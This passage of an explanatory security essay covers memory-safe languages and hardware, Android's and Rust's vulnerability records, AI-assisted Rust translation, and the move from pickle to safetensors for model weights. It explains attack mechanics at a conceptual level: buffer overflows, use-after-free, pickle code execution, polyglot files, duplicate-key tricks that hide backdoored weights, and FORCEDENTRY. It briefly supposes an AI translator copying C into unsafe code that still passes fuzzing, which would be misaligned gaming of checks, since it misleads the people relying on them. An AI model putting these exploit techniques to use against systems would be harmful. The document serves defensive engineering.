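Writing a good policy can be difficult. In *Trust Me If You Can*, Roth, Gröber and colleagues asked 13 web developers to deploy Trusted Types on a small application, and they identify the cleaning functions as the hard part. Ready-made ones remove all scripts from a string, but sites often include maps or advertisements from other companies, and these may insert scripts of their own. The developer then has to write a function that allows those scripts but blocks an attacker's. The paper also cites an earlier survey that found 88 cleaning functions, used on 102 web domains,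 that an attacker could get past. Thirteen people are too few to show how common each difficulty is, and Trusted Types was new to most developers at the time.

The browser is also part of the trusted base. PortSwigger's *Flaws in protection mechanism leaves websites more exposed to DOM XSS-based attacks* reports that the researcher Masato Kinugawa found several properties that Trusted Types failed to guard, so a site that used them unsafely was still open to attack.

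Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome, has supported Trusted Types since 2020. Other browser makers held back at first, partly because they thought most developers would find the policies too hard to write. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, changed its position in December 2023, and all the major browser engines have supported the feature since February 2026, according to web.dev's *February 2026 Baseline monthly digest* (2026). People with older browsers also benefit if a site has rewritten its scripts. MDN's guide *Trusted Types API* explains that, with one small addition, those scripts still send their text through the same cleaning functions, though older browsers don't require this.

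### Google's results

Kern reports that hundreds of complex web applications built on Google's hardened frameworks have together averaged less than one report of cross-site scripting a year. Google Photos, which used these frameworks from the start, has never had one. Across the hundreds of applications that use the safe database interfaces, nobody has reported an SQL injection flaw for more than a decade. In the mid-2010s, a single large application such as Gmail typically had tens of cross-site scripting flaws a year, according to *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*.

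These are Google's own counts of reported flaws, and there may be others that nobody has found. The low numbers are still some evidence that such flaws are rare, because Google pays outsiders to report them. By 2021 it had paid them millions of dollars for scripting flaws alone.

The types' contribution to the improvement is harder to measure. The product team that spent a year on its old code received 10 reports of DOM-based scripting flaws in the year before the change, 2 during it and 1 in the year after. These figures cover a single product with no comparison group, and Google was introducing other protections at the time.

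Wang and colleagues have better evidence from the company as a whole. After the checks began in 2018, DOM-based flaws became a smaller share of serious reports. A growing proportion of the remaining flaws were in old, exempt code, even though the number of exempt files was falling. A general improvement, such as safer browsers, should have helped old and new code alike, so the pattern suggests that the new rules caused much of the decline.

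The method may take more work at other companies. Google keeps most of its code in one shared repository, builds it with the same tools and requires a review of every change, so a small team can enforce a rule everywhere at once. Wang and colleagues say that an organisation without these arrangements can still use the method, and Google has published its checkers and safe libraries for anyone to use. But a company with hundreds of separate repositories would have to install the checks in each one and make sure no team turned them off.

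## Removing memory corruption with languages and hardware

When someone uploads a picture to the photo site, the server opens the file to make a thumbnail. Many image readers are written in C or C++, which let a program read or write memory at almost any address it can calculate. A mistake in the image reader can let an attacker take over the server by uploading a malicious picture, even if the site's database queries and web pages have no injection flaws.

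Suppose the reader copies the picture's caption into an array of 16 bytes:

```
char caption[16];
strcpy(caption, text_from_file);
```

The C function `strcpy` copies text into an array until it reaches a zero byte, even if the text is longer than the array. Programmers call this kind of mistake an out-of-bounds access. C programs often keep the array near the return address, which records where the program should continue when the current function ends. If the return address is 24 bytes from the start of the array, an attacker can supply 24 bytes of filler followed by an address of their choice, and the processor will jump to that address when the function ends. Attackers used to put their own code in the input and jump to it. Processors now block this, so attackers usually string together fragments of the program's existing code instead.

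A use-after-free is a mistake of timing:

```
free(photo);          // releases the memory
/* ... other work ... */
photo->draw(photo);   // uses it anyway
```

Here each photo's record includes the address of the function that draws it. Once the program releases the record, it may reuse the memory for something else, such as the caption of the next upload. An attacker who sends a caption of the right length can overwrite the old record, including that address, and the last line then jumps to an address the attacker chose.

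Careful checking doesn't always prevent memory errors in C. Kern gives the example of a function that adds two non-negative numbers to get a position in an array of 42 items, then rejects the position if it is negative or too large. If the sum is too big for the variable, it would normally wrap round to a negative number, which the check should catch. But the C standard classes this overflow as undefined behaviour, so a compiler may assume it never happens. Without overflow, two non-negative numbers can't have a negative sum, so the GCC compiler deletes the check for negative positions. With Kern's inputs, the compiled program tries to read memory more than 8 billion bytes before the start of the array. The standard lists over 200 kinds of undefined behaviour.

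### Bounds checks and garbage collection

A C array is little more than an address, so the program has no length to check a position against. Languages such as Java, Go and Rust store each array's length with it and check every position against that length before using the position. Kern says these checks often slow programs negligibly, partly because compilers can leave out checks they can prove unnecessary, such as those in a loop that stops at the end of the array.

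Bounds checks don't stop a program from using memory it has already released. Java and Go deal with this through garbage collection, in which the programmer never releases memory. A collector finds objects that the program can no longer reach and reuses only their memory. The drawing function in the example could still reach the photo, so the collector would keep it. The collector uses processor time and extra memory, and it may pause the program at awkward moments. This is acceptable in most applications but often not in an operating system's kernel or a small device's firmware.

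### Ownership and lifetimes in Rust

Rust is designed for low-level work and has no garbage collector. Its compiler works out when to release memory and rejects programs that might use it afterwards. Every value has one owner, usually a variable, and the program releases the value when its owner goes out of scope. Other parts of the program can borrow the value through a reference, and the compiler checks that no reference outlives the value. A reference's lifetime is the period in which it is valid.

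```
let photo = open_photo(file);
let title = &photo.title;    // borrows part of photo
drop(photo);                 // error: title still refers to photo
println!("{}", title);
```

This program would compile without its last line, because nothing would use the title after the photo was gone. Rust also lets a program have either many references that read a value or one that can change it, but not both at once. This rule prevents one part of the program from adding items to a list, and so forcing the list to move to a larger block of memory, while another part is still reading the old block.

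The compiler rejects some safe programs, which often frustrates beginners. It also can't check certain operations that low-level code needs, such as accessing hardware directly. Programmers put these operations in blocks marked `unsafe`, ideally wrapped in a safe abstraction, and are responsible for checking them themselves.

### Compiling old C with checked pointers

Fil-C compiles existing C and C++ programs so that they stop when they access memory wrongly. Each pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) has a hidden record of the block of memory it may access. The program can't change this record by writing ordinary data, so the caption in the first example could not overwrite anything beyond its array. A garbage collector prevents released memory from being reused while an old pointer to it remains.

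*Memory Safety Absolutists* (Sarnacki, 2026) describes the drawbacks. Programs may run a few times slower and have to use garbage collection, and they can't link directly to libraries built with an ordinary compiler. These drawbacks could be acceptable for many everyday tools, but not for many kernels, browsers and device drivers.

Some of Fil-C's supporters, including its author, argue that Rust shouldn't be called memory-safe because `unsafe` blocks can bypass its rules. Sarnacki replies with invented figures for a choice between preventing 99.9% of the problems in every program, as with Rust, and all of them in 90% of programs, as with Fil-C. The two suit different jobs, since Fil-C uses a garbage collector and people often choose Rust for programs that can't tolerate one. Fil-C also turns the original bugs into crashes without fixing them, and those crashes can still take a service offline.

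### Capabilities and memory tags in the processor

CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, does similar checks in hardware. It replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities, which hold an address, the range of memory that the program may access, and what it may do there. A separate bit, which programs can't write to directly, marks each capability as genuine. If an attacker overwrites part of a capability, the processor clears the bit and refuses to use the capability.

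A capability still works after the program has released the memory it points to. To stop use-after-free attacks, the system has to search memory for old capabilities and cancel them before reusing the space. Developers also have to recompile their programs, sometimes with small changes, and run them on a new chip. Arm shipped prototype boards in 2022, and most other early CHERI chips have been small ones for embedded devices.

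Memory tagging takes fewer resources and is already in some phones. In Arm's version, the processor attaches one of 16 tags to every 16 bytes of memory and stores a matching tag in unused bits of the pointer. If the tags differ, the processor reports an error. The software that allocates memory can give neighbouring blocks different tags, which reliably catches a write that runs off the end of one block into the next. It can also change a block's tag when the program releases it.

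There are only 16 tags, though, so if they are assigned at random, an old or misdirected pointer has a 1 in 16 chance of having the right one and going unnoticed. An attacker who can try 11 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once, although a wrong guess usually crashes the program, which may alert the defender. Researchers also showed in 2024 that attackers could learn the tags on a Google phone by exploiting the way processors run instructions ahead of time. Tags also don't separate two arrays inside the same block.

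Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, combines tagging with other defences. The processor checks tags at the moment of each access, and Apple added protections against leaking them. The memory allocator, the software that hands out blocks of memory, also keeps different types of object apart, so that an attacker can't easily replace a released photo record with a caption. The system covers the kernel and dozens of other important processes by default. Apple aimed to make spyware much harder and more expensive to develop, rather than to make memory corruption impossible.

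Compilers can add defences with even less overhead. CISA's *Eliminating Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities* (2025), an alert issued with the FBI, recommends canaries, which are known values placed next to an array. The program checks the canary before the function returns and stops if it has changed. This would catch the long caption, but not a write that skips over the canary.

| Approach | Rules out out-of-bounds access? | Rules out use-after-free? | What it depends on |
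|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds checks with garbage collection | Yes | Yes | The language's compiler and runtime software |
| Rust | Yes | Yes | The compiler and every `unsafe` block |
| Fil-C | Yes | Yes | The Fil-C compiler and runtime software |
| CHERI | Yes, if each pointer's range is right | Only if the system cancels old capabilities | The chip, compiler and memory allocator |
| Memory tagging | No, but catches most cases | No, but catches most cases | Attackers failing to guess or learn tags |
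| Canaries | No, but catches some writes | No | Attackers failing to skip or learn the value |

### Android's record

Android is the best-documented large system to have moved to memory-safe languages. According to CISA, its developers switched to them for new code in 2019 because Google had concluded that containing memory errors would cost more in the long run than preventing them. By Google's count, memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025.

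Most of the old C and C++ code stayed in use throughout, but the share could still fall quickly because people keep finding and fixing flaws in old code. Suppose a system contains 1,000 undiscovered memory flaws and people find and fix a fifth of them each year. If new code adds 200 a year, the number found each year stays at 200. If new code adds none, that number falls to 160, then 128, 102, 82 and 66, without anyone rewriting the old code.

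A falling share doesn't prove that there are fewer memory flaws, however. If researchers find 80 memory flaws and 20 others one year, then 80 memory flaws and 320 others the next, the share drops from 80% to 20% with no improvement in memory safety. Android's monthly totals vary a lot. Arghire reported 25 flaws of all kinds in October (*Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*, 2026) and more than 200 in November. Ten memory flaws would have been 40% of the October total but less than 5% of November's.

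Absolute counts are therefore more informative than shares. Google reported in 2022 that Android's memory-safety flaws had fallen from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, when their share was 35%. These figures imply that the total fell from about 293 to about 243, so the share did not fall just because people found more flaws of other kinds.

Vander Stoep also compares the languages' vulnerability rates. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust in 2025, and its developers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in them, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for Android's C and C++ was close to 1,000 per million. About 4% of the Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines, was in `unsafe` blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C and C++, they alone should have contained about 200 vulnerabilities.

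The sample is small, but chance can't explain a gap this large. Even if the true rate for Rust were five times the measured rate, it would be a thousandth of the rate for C. A bigger problem is that the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to search it for flaws. Google's developers also chose which components to write in Rust, and these may differ from the old ones. Comparing code of the same age and purpose would probably reduce Rust's advantage, though it would have to shrink enormously to disappear.

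The single flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, an image-reading library whose `unsafe` code could write past the end of a block of memory. Google found the mistake before any public release. Android's memory allocator would have stopped an attack anyway, because it surrounds large blocks with guard pages, areas of memory that no program may touch. The overflow therefore caused a crash instead of silently corrupting other data. Some devices use a different allocator, so Google is working with phone makers to make this one mandatory.

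Rust also seems to have saved Android's developers time. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size, made by overlapping groups of programmers. The Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review, and developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

### Memory errors in Rust's own libraries

Rust's standard library supplies basic parts, such as lists and text strings, to almost every Rust program. In November 2026 Microsoft's FORGE Lab announced that it had found memory-safety bugs in the library with an AI-powered scanner. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that in some cases a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger undefined behaviour, despite Rust's guarantee that this can't happen.

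Bae traces the bugs to `unsafe` code that trusted something it should not have:

- Some of it trusted other code not to panic, which is Rust's term for abandoning a task after an error. If a panic interrupts a function that is moving items between two lists, for instance, both lists may end up owning the same item and release it twice.
- Some trusted code supplied by the library's users to be correct. A sorting function might rely on the user's comparison function to give consistent answers, but a user can write one that answers at random without using `unsafe`.
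- Some trusted the underlying system. A library might accept a length from the operating system, for example, and use it without a check.

In Bae's view, mistakes about panics and users' code are familiar but still hard to avoid, while such tools have only recently become able to find bugs at the boundary with the operating system. Georgia Tech's *New Bugs Identified in Popular Programming Language* describes Rudra, an earlier tool for finding similar errors that Bae helped build as a doctoral student. In six and a half hours, Rudra doubled the number of known memory-safety bugs in Rust code.

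Rust's standard library may well contain more memory-safety bugs. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* reports that it has about 7,500 `unsafe` functions and another 3,000 safe ones that use `unsafe` code internally. Since November 2024, the Rust Foundation and Amazon's cloud division have run a public contest to verify the library with mathematical proofs, according to the foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*.

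The Rust compiler itself has bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes using Claude models to search for them, partly by asking the models to prove that safe Rust is safe. Faisal's *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (2026) reports that the models found several dozen problems. In one case, the compiler accepted a five-line safe program that reads memory after releasing it. The program starts to borrow an item in an array and, while still computing which item, gives part of the array away. The compiler had failed to detect this conflict since 2019, and about 178 similar issues were open.

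*What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) describes an older hole in the borrow checker, reported in October 2026. The Rust project considers it unlikely that programmers would trigger the bug by accident, because exploiting it takes deliberately malicious code. As with Google's query types, the bug mainly endangers services that run strangers' code. A person who uploads a picture to the photo site can't exploit it, because they can't choose the site's source code.

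The Rust Project's *Project Zero* is a plan to fix every known hole in the language's type system. According to the plan, these bugs have rarely if ever affected production systems. Many remain open because the obvious fixes would also break valid programs, so the developers first have to rebuild parts of the compiler.

The guarantee for a Rust program therefore depends on a sizeable trusted base: the compiler, the standard library, every `unsafe` block in the program and its other libraries, and the operating system and hardware. On Linux, for example, a safe Rust program can open a special file that represents its own memory and overwrite anything in it. But in an ordinary C program, the trusted base includes every line, because any line could corrupt memory. Experts can also fix a flaw in Rust's standard library once for everyone, although developers must then rebuild their programs with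 the new version.

### Why the counts are hard to compare

In *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, Kobzol (2026) argues that the Rust and C/C++ communities treat potential memory errors in libraries differently. Kobzol is responding to the argument, sometimes made, that the number of published Rust vulnerabilities shows the language is no safer than C.

Counts of vulnerability reports don't compare Rust and C fairly because the two communities assign blame differently. A Rust library is at fault if any safe program could use it to corrupt memory, even if no real program does, so its maintainers may publish a vulnerability for a function that misbehaves only when a caller does something bizarre. In C, giving `strcpy` an array that is too small can corrupt memory, but the C community blames the calling program, and `strcpy` itself gets no vulnerability report. If 50 programs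 misuse the function, there may be 50 reports, or none if nobody notices. A fair comparison would count exploitable flaws in finished programs of similar size and purpose.

### Rewriting old code with AI

Writing a program in Rust does not fix memory bugs in the C libraries it still uses. CISA acknowledges that rewriting takes significant effort and advises companies to do it in phases. It recommends writing new code in a memory-safe language first, then replacing the old code that has the most privileges or is most exposed to attackers.

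AI could make the second phase much cheaper. In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry propose using it to translate important open-source libraries into Rust, especially widely used ones with few resources. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how the company tried this on giflib, a C library for GIF images. Giflib was a sensible place to start because image libraries routinely open files from strangers.

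Google's security team used an automated AI process to translate the library from C to Rust. The team then checked the result with differential fuzzing, which means running the old and new versions on the same generated inputs and comparing their behavior. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the Rust version kept the original's speed, but the AI's translations still needed human oversight.

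Fuzzing can show that the new library still reads GIFs as the old one did, but only for the inputs it tries. The Rust compiler protects against memory corruption on every input, provided that the translation has little `unsafe` code and experts have checked it. An AI that copied the C line by line into `unsafe` blocks could pass every fuzzing test and leave the old flaws in place. If a malformed picture makes the C version corrupt memory, the Rust version should behave differently, and a person may have to decide how.

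There is another gap if C programs call the new library, because they can pass it a wrong address or length, and Rust cannot check every such value.

*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes work at Intel on larger translations from C to Rust and on testing at scale whether the two versions are equivalent.

AI may also make some rewriting unnecessary. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs show that the code finishes without a crash or memory error on every input within their limits, whereas fuzzing tests only a sample. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 particular ways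 of calling the libraries, so a program that calls them in some other way has no such guarantee. The proofs are also limited to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of a Linux computer with one type of processor.

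## Storing model weights in a file that cannot run code

A memory-safe loader wouldn't protect the model site from earlier if the file format let an upload choose functions for the loader to call. Pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, allows this, and for years most people who shared AI models used it.

### How a pickle runs a program

Python's pickle format can save almost any object, including types that programmers define themselves. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the object, and the loader carries them out one at a time. *Never a dill moment*, an article by the security company Trail of Bits, describes the loader as a small machine with a stack, a pile of unfinished results. Each instruction adds something to the top or takes something off. To rebuild a list of two numbers, the loader puts an empty list on the stack, adds the two numbers on top, and then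 moves them into the list. At the STOP instruction, it returns whatever is on top.

Two other instructions can do much more:

- GLOBAL fetches a Python function by name and puts it on the stack.
- REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back.

Legitimate files need these instructions. To rebuild a calendar date, for example, the loader has to call Python's date type with the saved values. But the loader takes the function's name from the file, and Python has functions that run any text as a program or pass it to the operating system as a command. A file that names one of those functions runs its author's program while the model is loading. GLOBAL can be dangerous even without REDUCE, because fetching something from a Python module runs the code in that module.

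The victim may not notice the attack. When Trail of Bits added a harmless command to a pickled list, loading the file ran the command and then returned the list as usual. An attacker's program could also alter the model as it loads, perhaps only on computers in a particular time zone.

Pickle is dangerous because one of its instructions can reach everything else in Python. Its machine is otherwise very limited. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, and a file can't rewrite its own instructions. Judging formats only by how much they can compute, as in the LangSec ranking, could therefore make pickle seem fairly safe. A designer also has to consider what a file's instructions can reach.

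Python's documentation tells users to unpickle only data they trust, but this advice doesn't help a site built to accept files from strangers. When Trail of Bits raised the problem with the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, they said they would consider adding more warnings but that users were responsible for judging whether a model was trustworthy. Trail of Bits thought this was inadequate because an attacker could hide malicious code in a well-known model whose published source code looked harmless. It recommended replacing pickle with a format that holds only data.

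### Inside a safetensors file

Hugging Face, whose Hub website lets anyone upload and share models, released such a format, safetensors, in 2022. The format's documentation, *Crate safetensors*, explains why existing alternatives were unsuitable. Protobuf had a file size limit of 2 gigabytes. NumPy's compressed format was vulnerable to zip bombs, small files that expand until they fill the computer's memory. H5 was nearly suitable, but its library had about 210,000 lines of code and a history of use-after-free bugs.

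A safetensors file has three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header is JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape (its dimensions) and position in the data. The rest of the file contains the tensors' numbers, one tensor after another. The header may also have an entry called `__metadata__` for notes, such as which library wrote the file, but every note must be plain text.

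Suppose a file holds one tensor called "w", with two rows of three 32-bit floating-point numbers. Each number takes 4 bytes, so the data takes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes. The shortest header is 57 characters long:

```
{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}
```

The complete file could therefore be 8 + 57 + 24 = 89 bytes. Hugging Face's own software adds spaces to the header until its length is a multiple of eight, here 64, so that the numbers start at a convenient place for the processor. The file is then 96 bytes long:

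| Bytes, counting from 0 | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | The header length, 64 |
| 8–64 | The 57 characters of JSON |
| 65–71 | Seven spaces |
| 72–83 | The first row of w |
| 84–95 | The second row of w |

The positions 0 and 24 given in the header are measured from the start of the data, so they stay the same however many spaces the software adds.

### The loader's checks

The source code of the loader's version 0.7.0, docs.rs' *safetensors/tensor.rs*, checks a file in this order:

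1. The file has at least eight bytes, and the header length they give is no more than 100,000,000.
2. The header fits inside the file.
3. The header is valid text and valid JSON, and each tensor has a permitted number type, a shape, and a start and end position.
4. The first tensor starts at position 0, and each later one starts exactly where the previous one ends.
5. Each tensor's shape and number type give exactly the number of bytes between its start and end. If a multiplication produces a number too large for the computer's ordinary arithmetic, the loader rejects the file.
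6. The last tensor ends exactly where the file ends.

For the example file, the loader multiplies 2 by 3 by 32 to get 192 bits, or 24 bytes, which matches the distance between positions 0 and 24. It then adds 8, 64 and 24 to get 96, the file's length.

The fourth check rules out both gaps and overlaps in the data. One of the library's tests is a file with ten tensors that all point to the same 16 bytes. A program that copied each tensor would need ten times as much memory as the file has data, and an attacker could add more tensors until the server ran out of memory. Hugging Face says that because overlaps are forbidden, loading a file should never take more memory than the file's size.

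The limit on header size also protects memory, since the loader has to parse all the JSON before it can find any tensor. A legitimate model is unlikely to come near the limit, because the header has room for about a million tensors if each entry takes about 100 bytes.

The loader doesn't check the numbers, so a tensor can contain infinity or the special value for "not a number", and either might make the model useless. But nothing in the file can make the loader call a function, which is the property the model site's owners wanted.

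### What users gave up and gained

People who switch from pickle can no longer save custom code or objects of their own types in the file. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) notes that the format also leaves out a model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together, and that this might deter some developers. Users must get the architecture from another source, which may contain code.

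Safetensors also has a smaller restriction on how numbers are laid out in memory. PyTorch can treat every second column of a large array as a separate tensor without copying the data. To save that tensor as safetensors, a program must first pack the columns together. According to the documentation, there was no known case where storing it unpacked would be useful.

In return, users got much faster loading. The operating system can map a safetensors file into memory, so a program can use the numbers without making an extra copy. The program can also read the header and then fetch only the tensors it needs, which helps when several processors each hold part of a large model. Hugging Face reports that loading BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight graphics processors (GPUs) took 45 seconds instead of 10 minutes. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*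 mentions a speed-up of around 100 times for loading on an ordinary processor.

Both figures come from organisations that promoted the format, and neither comes with a full description of the test. For GPUs in general, Hugging Face claims only that loading is at least as fast as with PyTorch's own format. Still, the speed probably did a lot for security, because it gave even people who never worried about malicious files a reason to switch. Many other ways of removing a class of attack, such as data diodes, make a system slower or less convenient.

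### The 2023 audit

Before making safetensors their default, Hugging Face, Stability AI and the AI research group EleutherAI paid for an outside review. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) report in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* that two consultants from the security company that had warned about pickle spent a week reviewing the library. They made ten findings, none of high severity. EleutherAI stresses in its summary that they found no critical flaw that would let a file run code.

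The library's memory safety was good. It was written in Rust, and its only `unsafe` code was a small amount in the part that connects it to Python. However, the consultants rated its arithmetic and input checking as weak. The tests covered more than 87% of the library's lines, but few of them used malicious files.

| Finding | Severity | Result by the end of April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra bytes could follow the last tensor | Medium | The loader rejects such files |
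| A size calculation could overflow | Medium | The loader checks for overflow |
| The library had too few tests with malicious files | Medium | Hugging Face added tests and checks |
| A request for part of a tensor could go beyond its edge | Low | The library checks such requests |
| Parsers could disagree about repeated names | Low | Hugging Face improved the documentation |
| Installers could choose old, vulnerable versions of other packages | Low | The project specifies which versions to use |
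| Saving a file might crash on bad header text | Informational | Hugging Face removed the possible crash |
| Tensors could contain infinity or "not a number" | Informational | Hugging Face documented this |
| Tensors could be empty | Informational | No lasting change |
| The tool for converting pickles could run their code | Undetermined | The tool shows a warning and asks for confirmation |

The consultants counted nine of the ten as resolved, but Hugging Face had addressed three of those only by changing the documentation or adding a warning. The conversion tool, for example, could still run an attacker's code if the user ignored the warning, because it had to load the pickle before converting it.

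Hugging Face tried to ban empty tensors, then reversed the change because PyTorch and other libraries produce them. *SafeTensors F002 Zero-Size Offset Bypass*, a later bug report, describes as a flaw that an empty tensor can share its starting position with a non-empty one. This looks harmless, since an empty tensor has no bytes to overlap, and the report confirms that the loader rejects real overlaps.

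Two people can't find every flaw in a week, and the audit report says its list shouldn't be treated as complete. But they had little code to read. The library is about 400 lines long according to its documentation, and even in version 0.7.0 the main source file has fewer than 900 lines before its tests. Security also depends on the JSON parser, which is a separate library.

### One file in two formats

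The most serious finding was that extra bytes could follow the last tensor, which let an attacker make a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once. A safetensors loader starts at the beginning of a file, while a ZIP program looks for the archive's table of contents at the end and usually tolerates other data before the archive. In 2023 an attacker could append a ZIP archive to a safetensors file, and both programs would accept the result.

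This matters for models because Keras, another AI library, stores its models in ZIP archives. An attacker could attach a Keras model with a backdoor to a harmless safetensors model. A website might inspect the safetensors model and approve the file, but a user's software might then recognise it as Keras and load the backdoored model. To demonstrate the problem, the consultants published their report as a polyglot. It opens as a PDF, but anyone who unzips it finds four example files that combine safetensors with other formats.

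They also described a second method, which doesn't need bytes at the end. Many formats start with a signature, a fixed set of bytes that identifies the file type. Safetensors files start with the header length instead, so an attacker can choose a length whose bytes match another format's signature. The limit on header length rules out many signatures. For instance, the PNG signature, read as a header length, is more than 700 quadrillion bytes.

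The loader now requires every byte after the header to belong to a tensor. Hugging Face says that this prevents polyglots, but an attacker could still list an extra tensor of single-byte numbers at the end of the file and store a ZIP archive in it. All six checks would pass, since the loader accepts any numbers. The extra tensor would appear in the header, where a site could notice a name that the model doesn't use. It would be safer for the model site to choose the loader itself and never let software infer the format from a file's contents.

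### Two parsers that load different models

A file can also be ambiguous within a single format. JSON's standards don't specify what a parser should do if the same name appears twice. Python's built-in parser keeps the last entry, while a popular Go parser keeps the first. *duplicate names in json* explains that Python's parser collects all the pairs in a list and then turns the list into a dictionary, where a later value replaces an earlier one.

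Suppose an attacker writes this header, with the types and shapes left out here to save space:

```
{"w":     {"data_offsets":[0,24]},
 "spare": {"data_offsets":[24,48]},
 "w":     {"data_offsets":[24,48]},
 "spare": {"data_offsets":[0,24]}}
```

A parser that keeps the first entries takes w from the first 24 bytes, and one that keeps the last entries takes it from the second 24. Either way, the two tensors fill the data with no gaps or overlaps, so the loader's other checks can't detect the trick. If the model uses only w, and its software ignores tensors it doesn't need, the attacker can store harmless weights in one half and weights with a backdoor in the other. A scanner with one parser would then approve the harmless weights, and a server with the other parser would run the ones with the backdoor.

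According to Dahlgren and colleagues, Hugging Face's loader rejected repeated names, but an independent reader written in Python accepted them. The format's rules now forbid repeated names, though some parsers may not enforce this, according to the documentation. The consultants had recommended that the next version replace JSON with a simple binary layout and add a signature and a version number, but the format still has none of these.

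Readers also disagree in smaller ways. The rules require the header to begin with a `{`, but version 0.7.0 has that check switched off, with a note to add it in version 0.4.0. Version 0.7.0 will therefore load a file whose header starts with a space, while a stricter reader will reject it. Hugging Face's JavaScript reader, *parse safetensors metadata*, limits the header to 25 million bytes, a quarter of the usual limit. These differences seem more likely to cause confusion than attacks, because one reader refuses the file.

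Similar problems affect other formats, including GGUF, which is popular for running language models on personal computers. Attackers can append malware to GGUF files too. *GGUF-PY-F004 Tensor Offset Aliasing*, a bug report, describes a file that lists two tensors at the same position. The main program for running GGUF models rejects the file, but a Python reader accepts it and gives both tensors the same numbers.

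### Readers that skip the checks

Anyone can write a safetensors reader in another language, and the format's safety then depends on whether that reader repeats the checks. *SafeTensors C++ Integer Overflow PoC* describes one that didn't check for overflow. The reader used 64-bit whole numbers, which wrap round after about 18 quintillion. The attacker's file lists a tensor with the shape

4,194,305 × 4,194,305 × 211,106,198,978,564.

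The true product is far more than 18 quintillion, but it wraps around to 4. At four bytes per number, the program reserves 16 bytes. It then fills the tensor using the original shape, and so writes past the end of the block.

The consultants had found the same mistake in 2023 in Hugging Face's loader, which is written in Rust. Rust's bounds checks would have turned the mistake into a crash, but in C++ it corrupts memory.

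*safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC* describes a different failure in a newer C reader from the same project. A 75-byte file declares a million numbers but contains only one. The reader has a function that would catch this, but only the project's own tests call it. A program that relies on the declared shape will read memory past the end of the file's data. According to the report, this doesn't by itself let an attacker run code, and its author found no real program using the new reader.

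A programmer who uses that reader can call the checking function first, but has to know about it and remember to call it. A safer design would follow Google's query types and let a program get a tensor only from a file that has passed the check.

### An image decoder that became a computer

Picture formats aren't meant to run programs either. In 2021 researchers captured FORCEDENTRY, an attack on a Saudi activist's iPhone by NSO Group, a company that sells hacking tools to governments. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's security research team Project Zero, worked out how the attack made a picture file act as a working computer.

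The attack arrived in Apple's message app as a file whose name ended in `.gif`. The phone began processing it before showing the message, so the victim didn't have to tap anything. Apple's image library inferred the format from the file's contents rather than its name, so anyone who could send a message could reach more than 20 image decoders. The file was really a PDF containing an image in JBIG2, a format from the 1990s for compressing black-and-white scans.

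The JBIG2 decoder had an overflow bug. It stored the total number of symbols in the image as a 32-bit number, and the attacker's values made that total wrap round to a small one. The decoder therefore reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. The attacker carefully arranged for this to replace the recorded height of the page with a huge number. The decoder then treated much of the phone's memory as part of the page, so its drawing commands could change whatever was there.

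But the attackers still had to calculate where to write, because a phone puts code and data at different memory addresses each time. In a web browser, they could have used JavaScript for the arithmetic. The JBIG2 image format has no programming language, so they used its drawing commands to simulate a computer.

JBIG2 saves space by storing one copy of each letter's shape and reusing it wherever a similar letter appears. To correct small differences, it can combine the stored shape with a second pattern, pixel by pixel, using logical operations such as AND and XOR. AND gives 1 only if both bits are 1. XOR gives 1 only if the two bits differ, so XOR with 1 flips a bit. An AND followed by a flip makes a NAND gate, and NAND gates are enough to build any digital circuit. The attackers used more than 70,000 commands to build a small computer that could store values and add and compare 64-bit numbers.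 It searched the phone's memory and ran the first steps of the next stage of the attack.

Apple fixed the overflow in September 2021. It also moved GIF processing into a part of the system with fewer privileges and reduced the number of formats an attacker could reach this way.

JBIG2's drawing commands could do complex computation, but only on the pixels of a page until a memory bug let them reach further. Pickle's instructions compute very little, but they can access all of Python without any bug. A safetensors header contains only names, types, shapes and positions, so even if a program that reads the file had a memory bug, an attacker would have no drawing commands to build a computer from.

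That makes an attack harder, though some attackers need much less. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) describes a later iPhone attack that used another image format, WebP. The image made the decoder write a single value 88 bytes past the end of a table, after which decoding failed, and the attack built on that one write. It did not build another computer out of image operations, as the author had first suspected.

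### Safetensors in 2026

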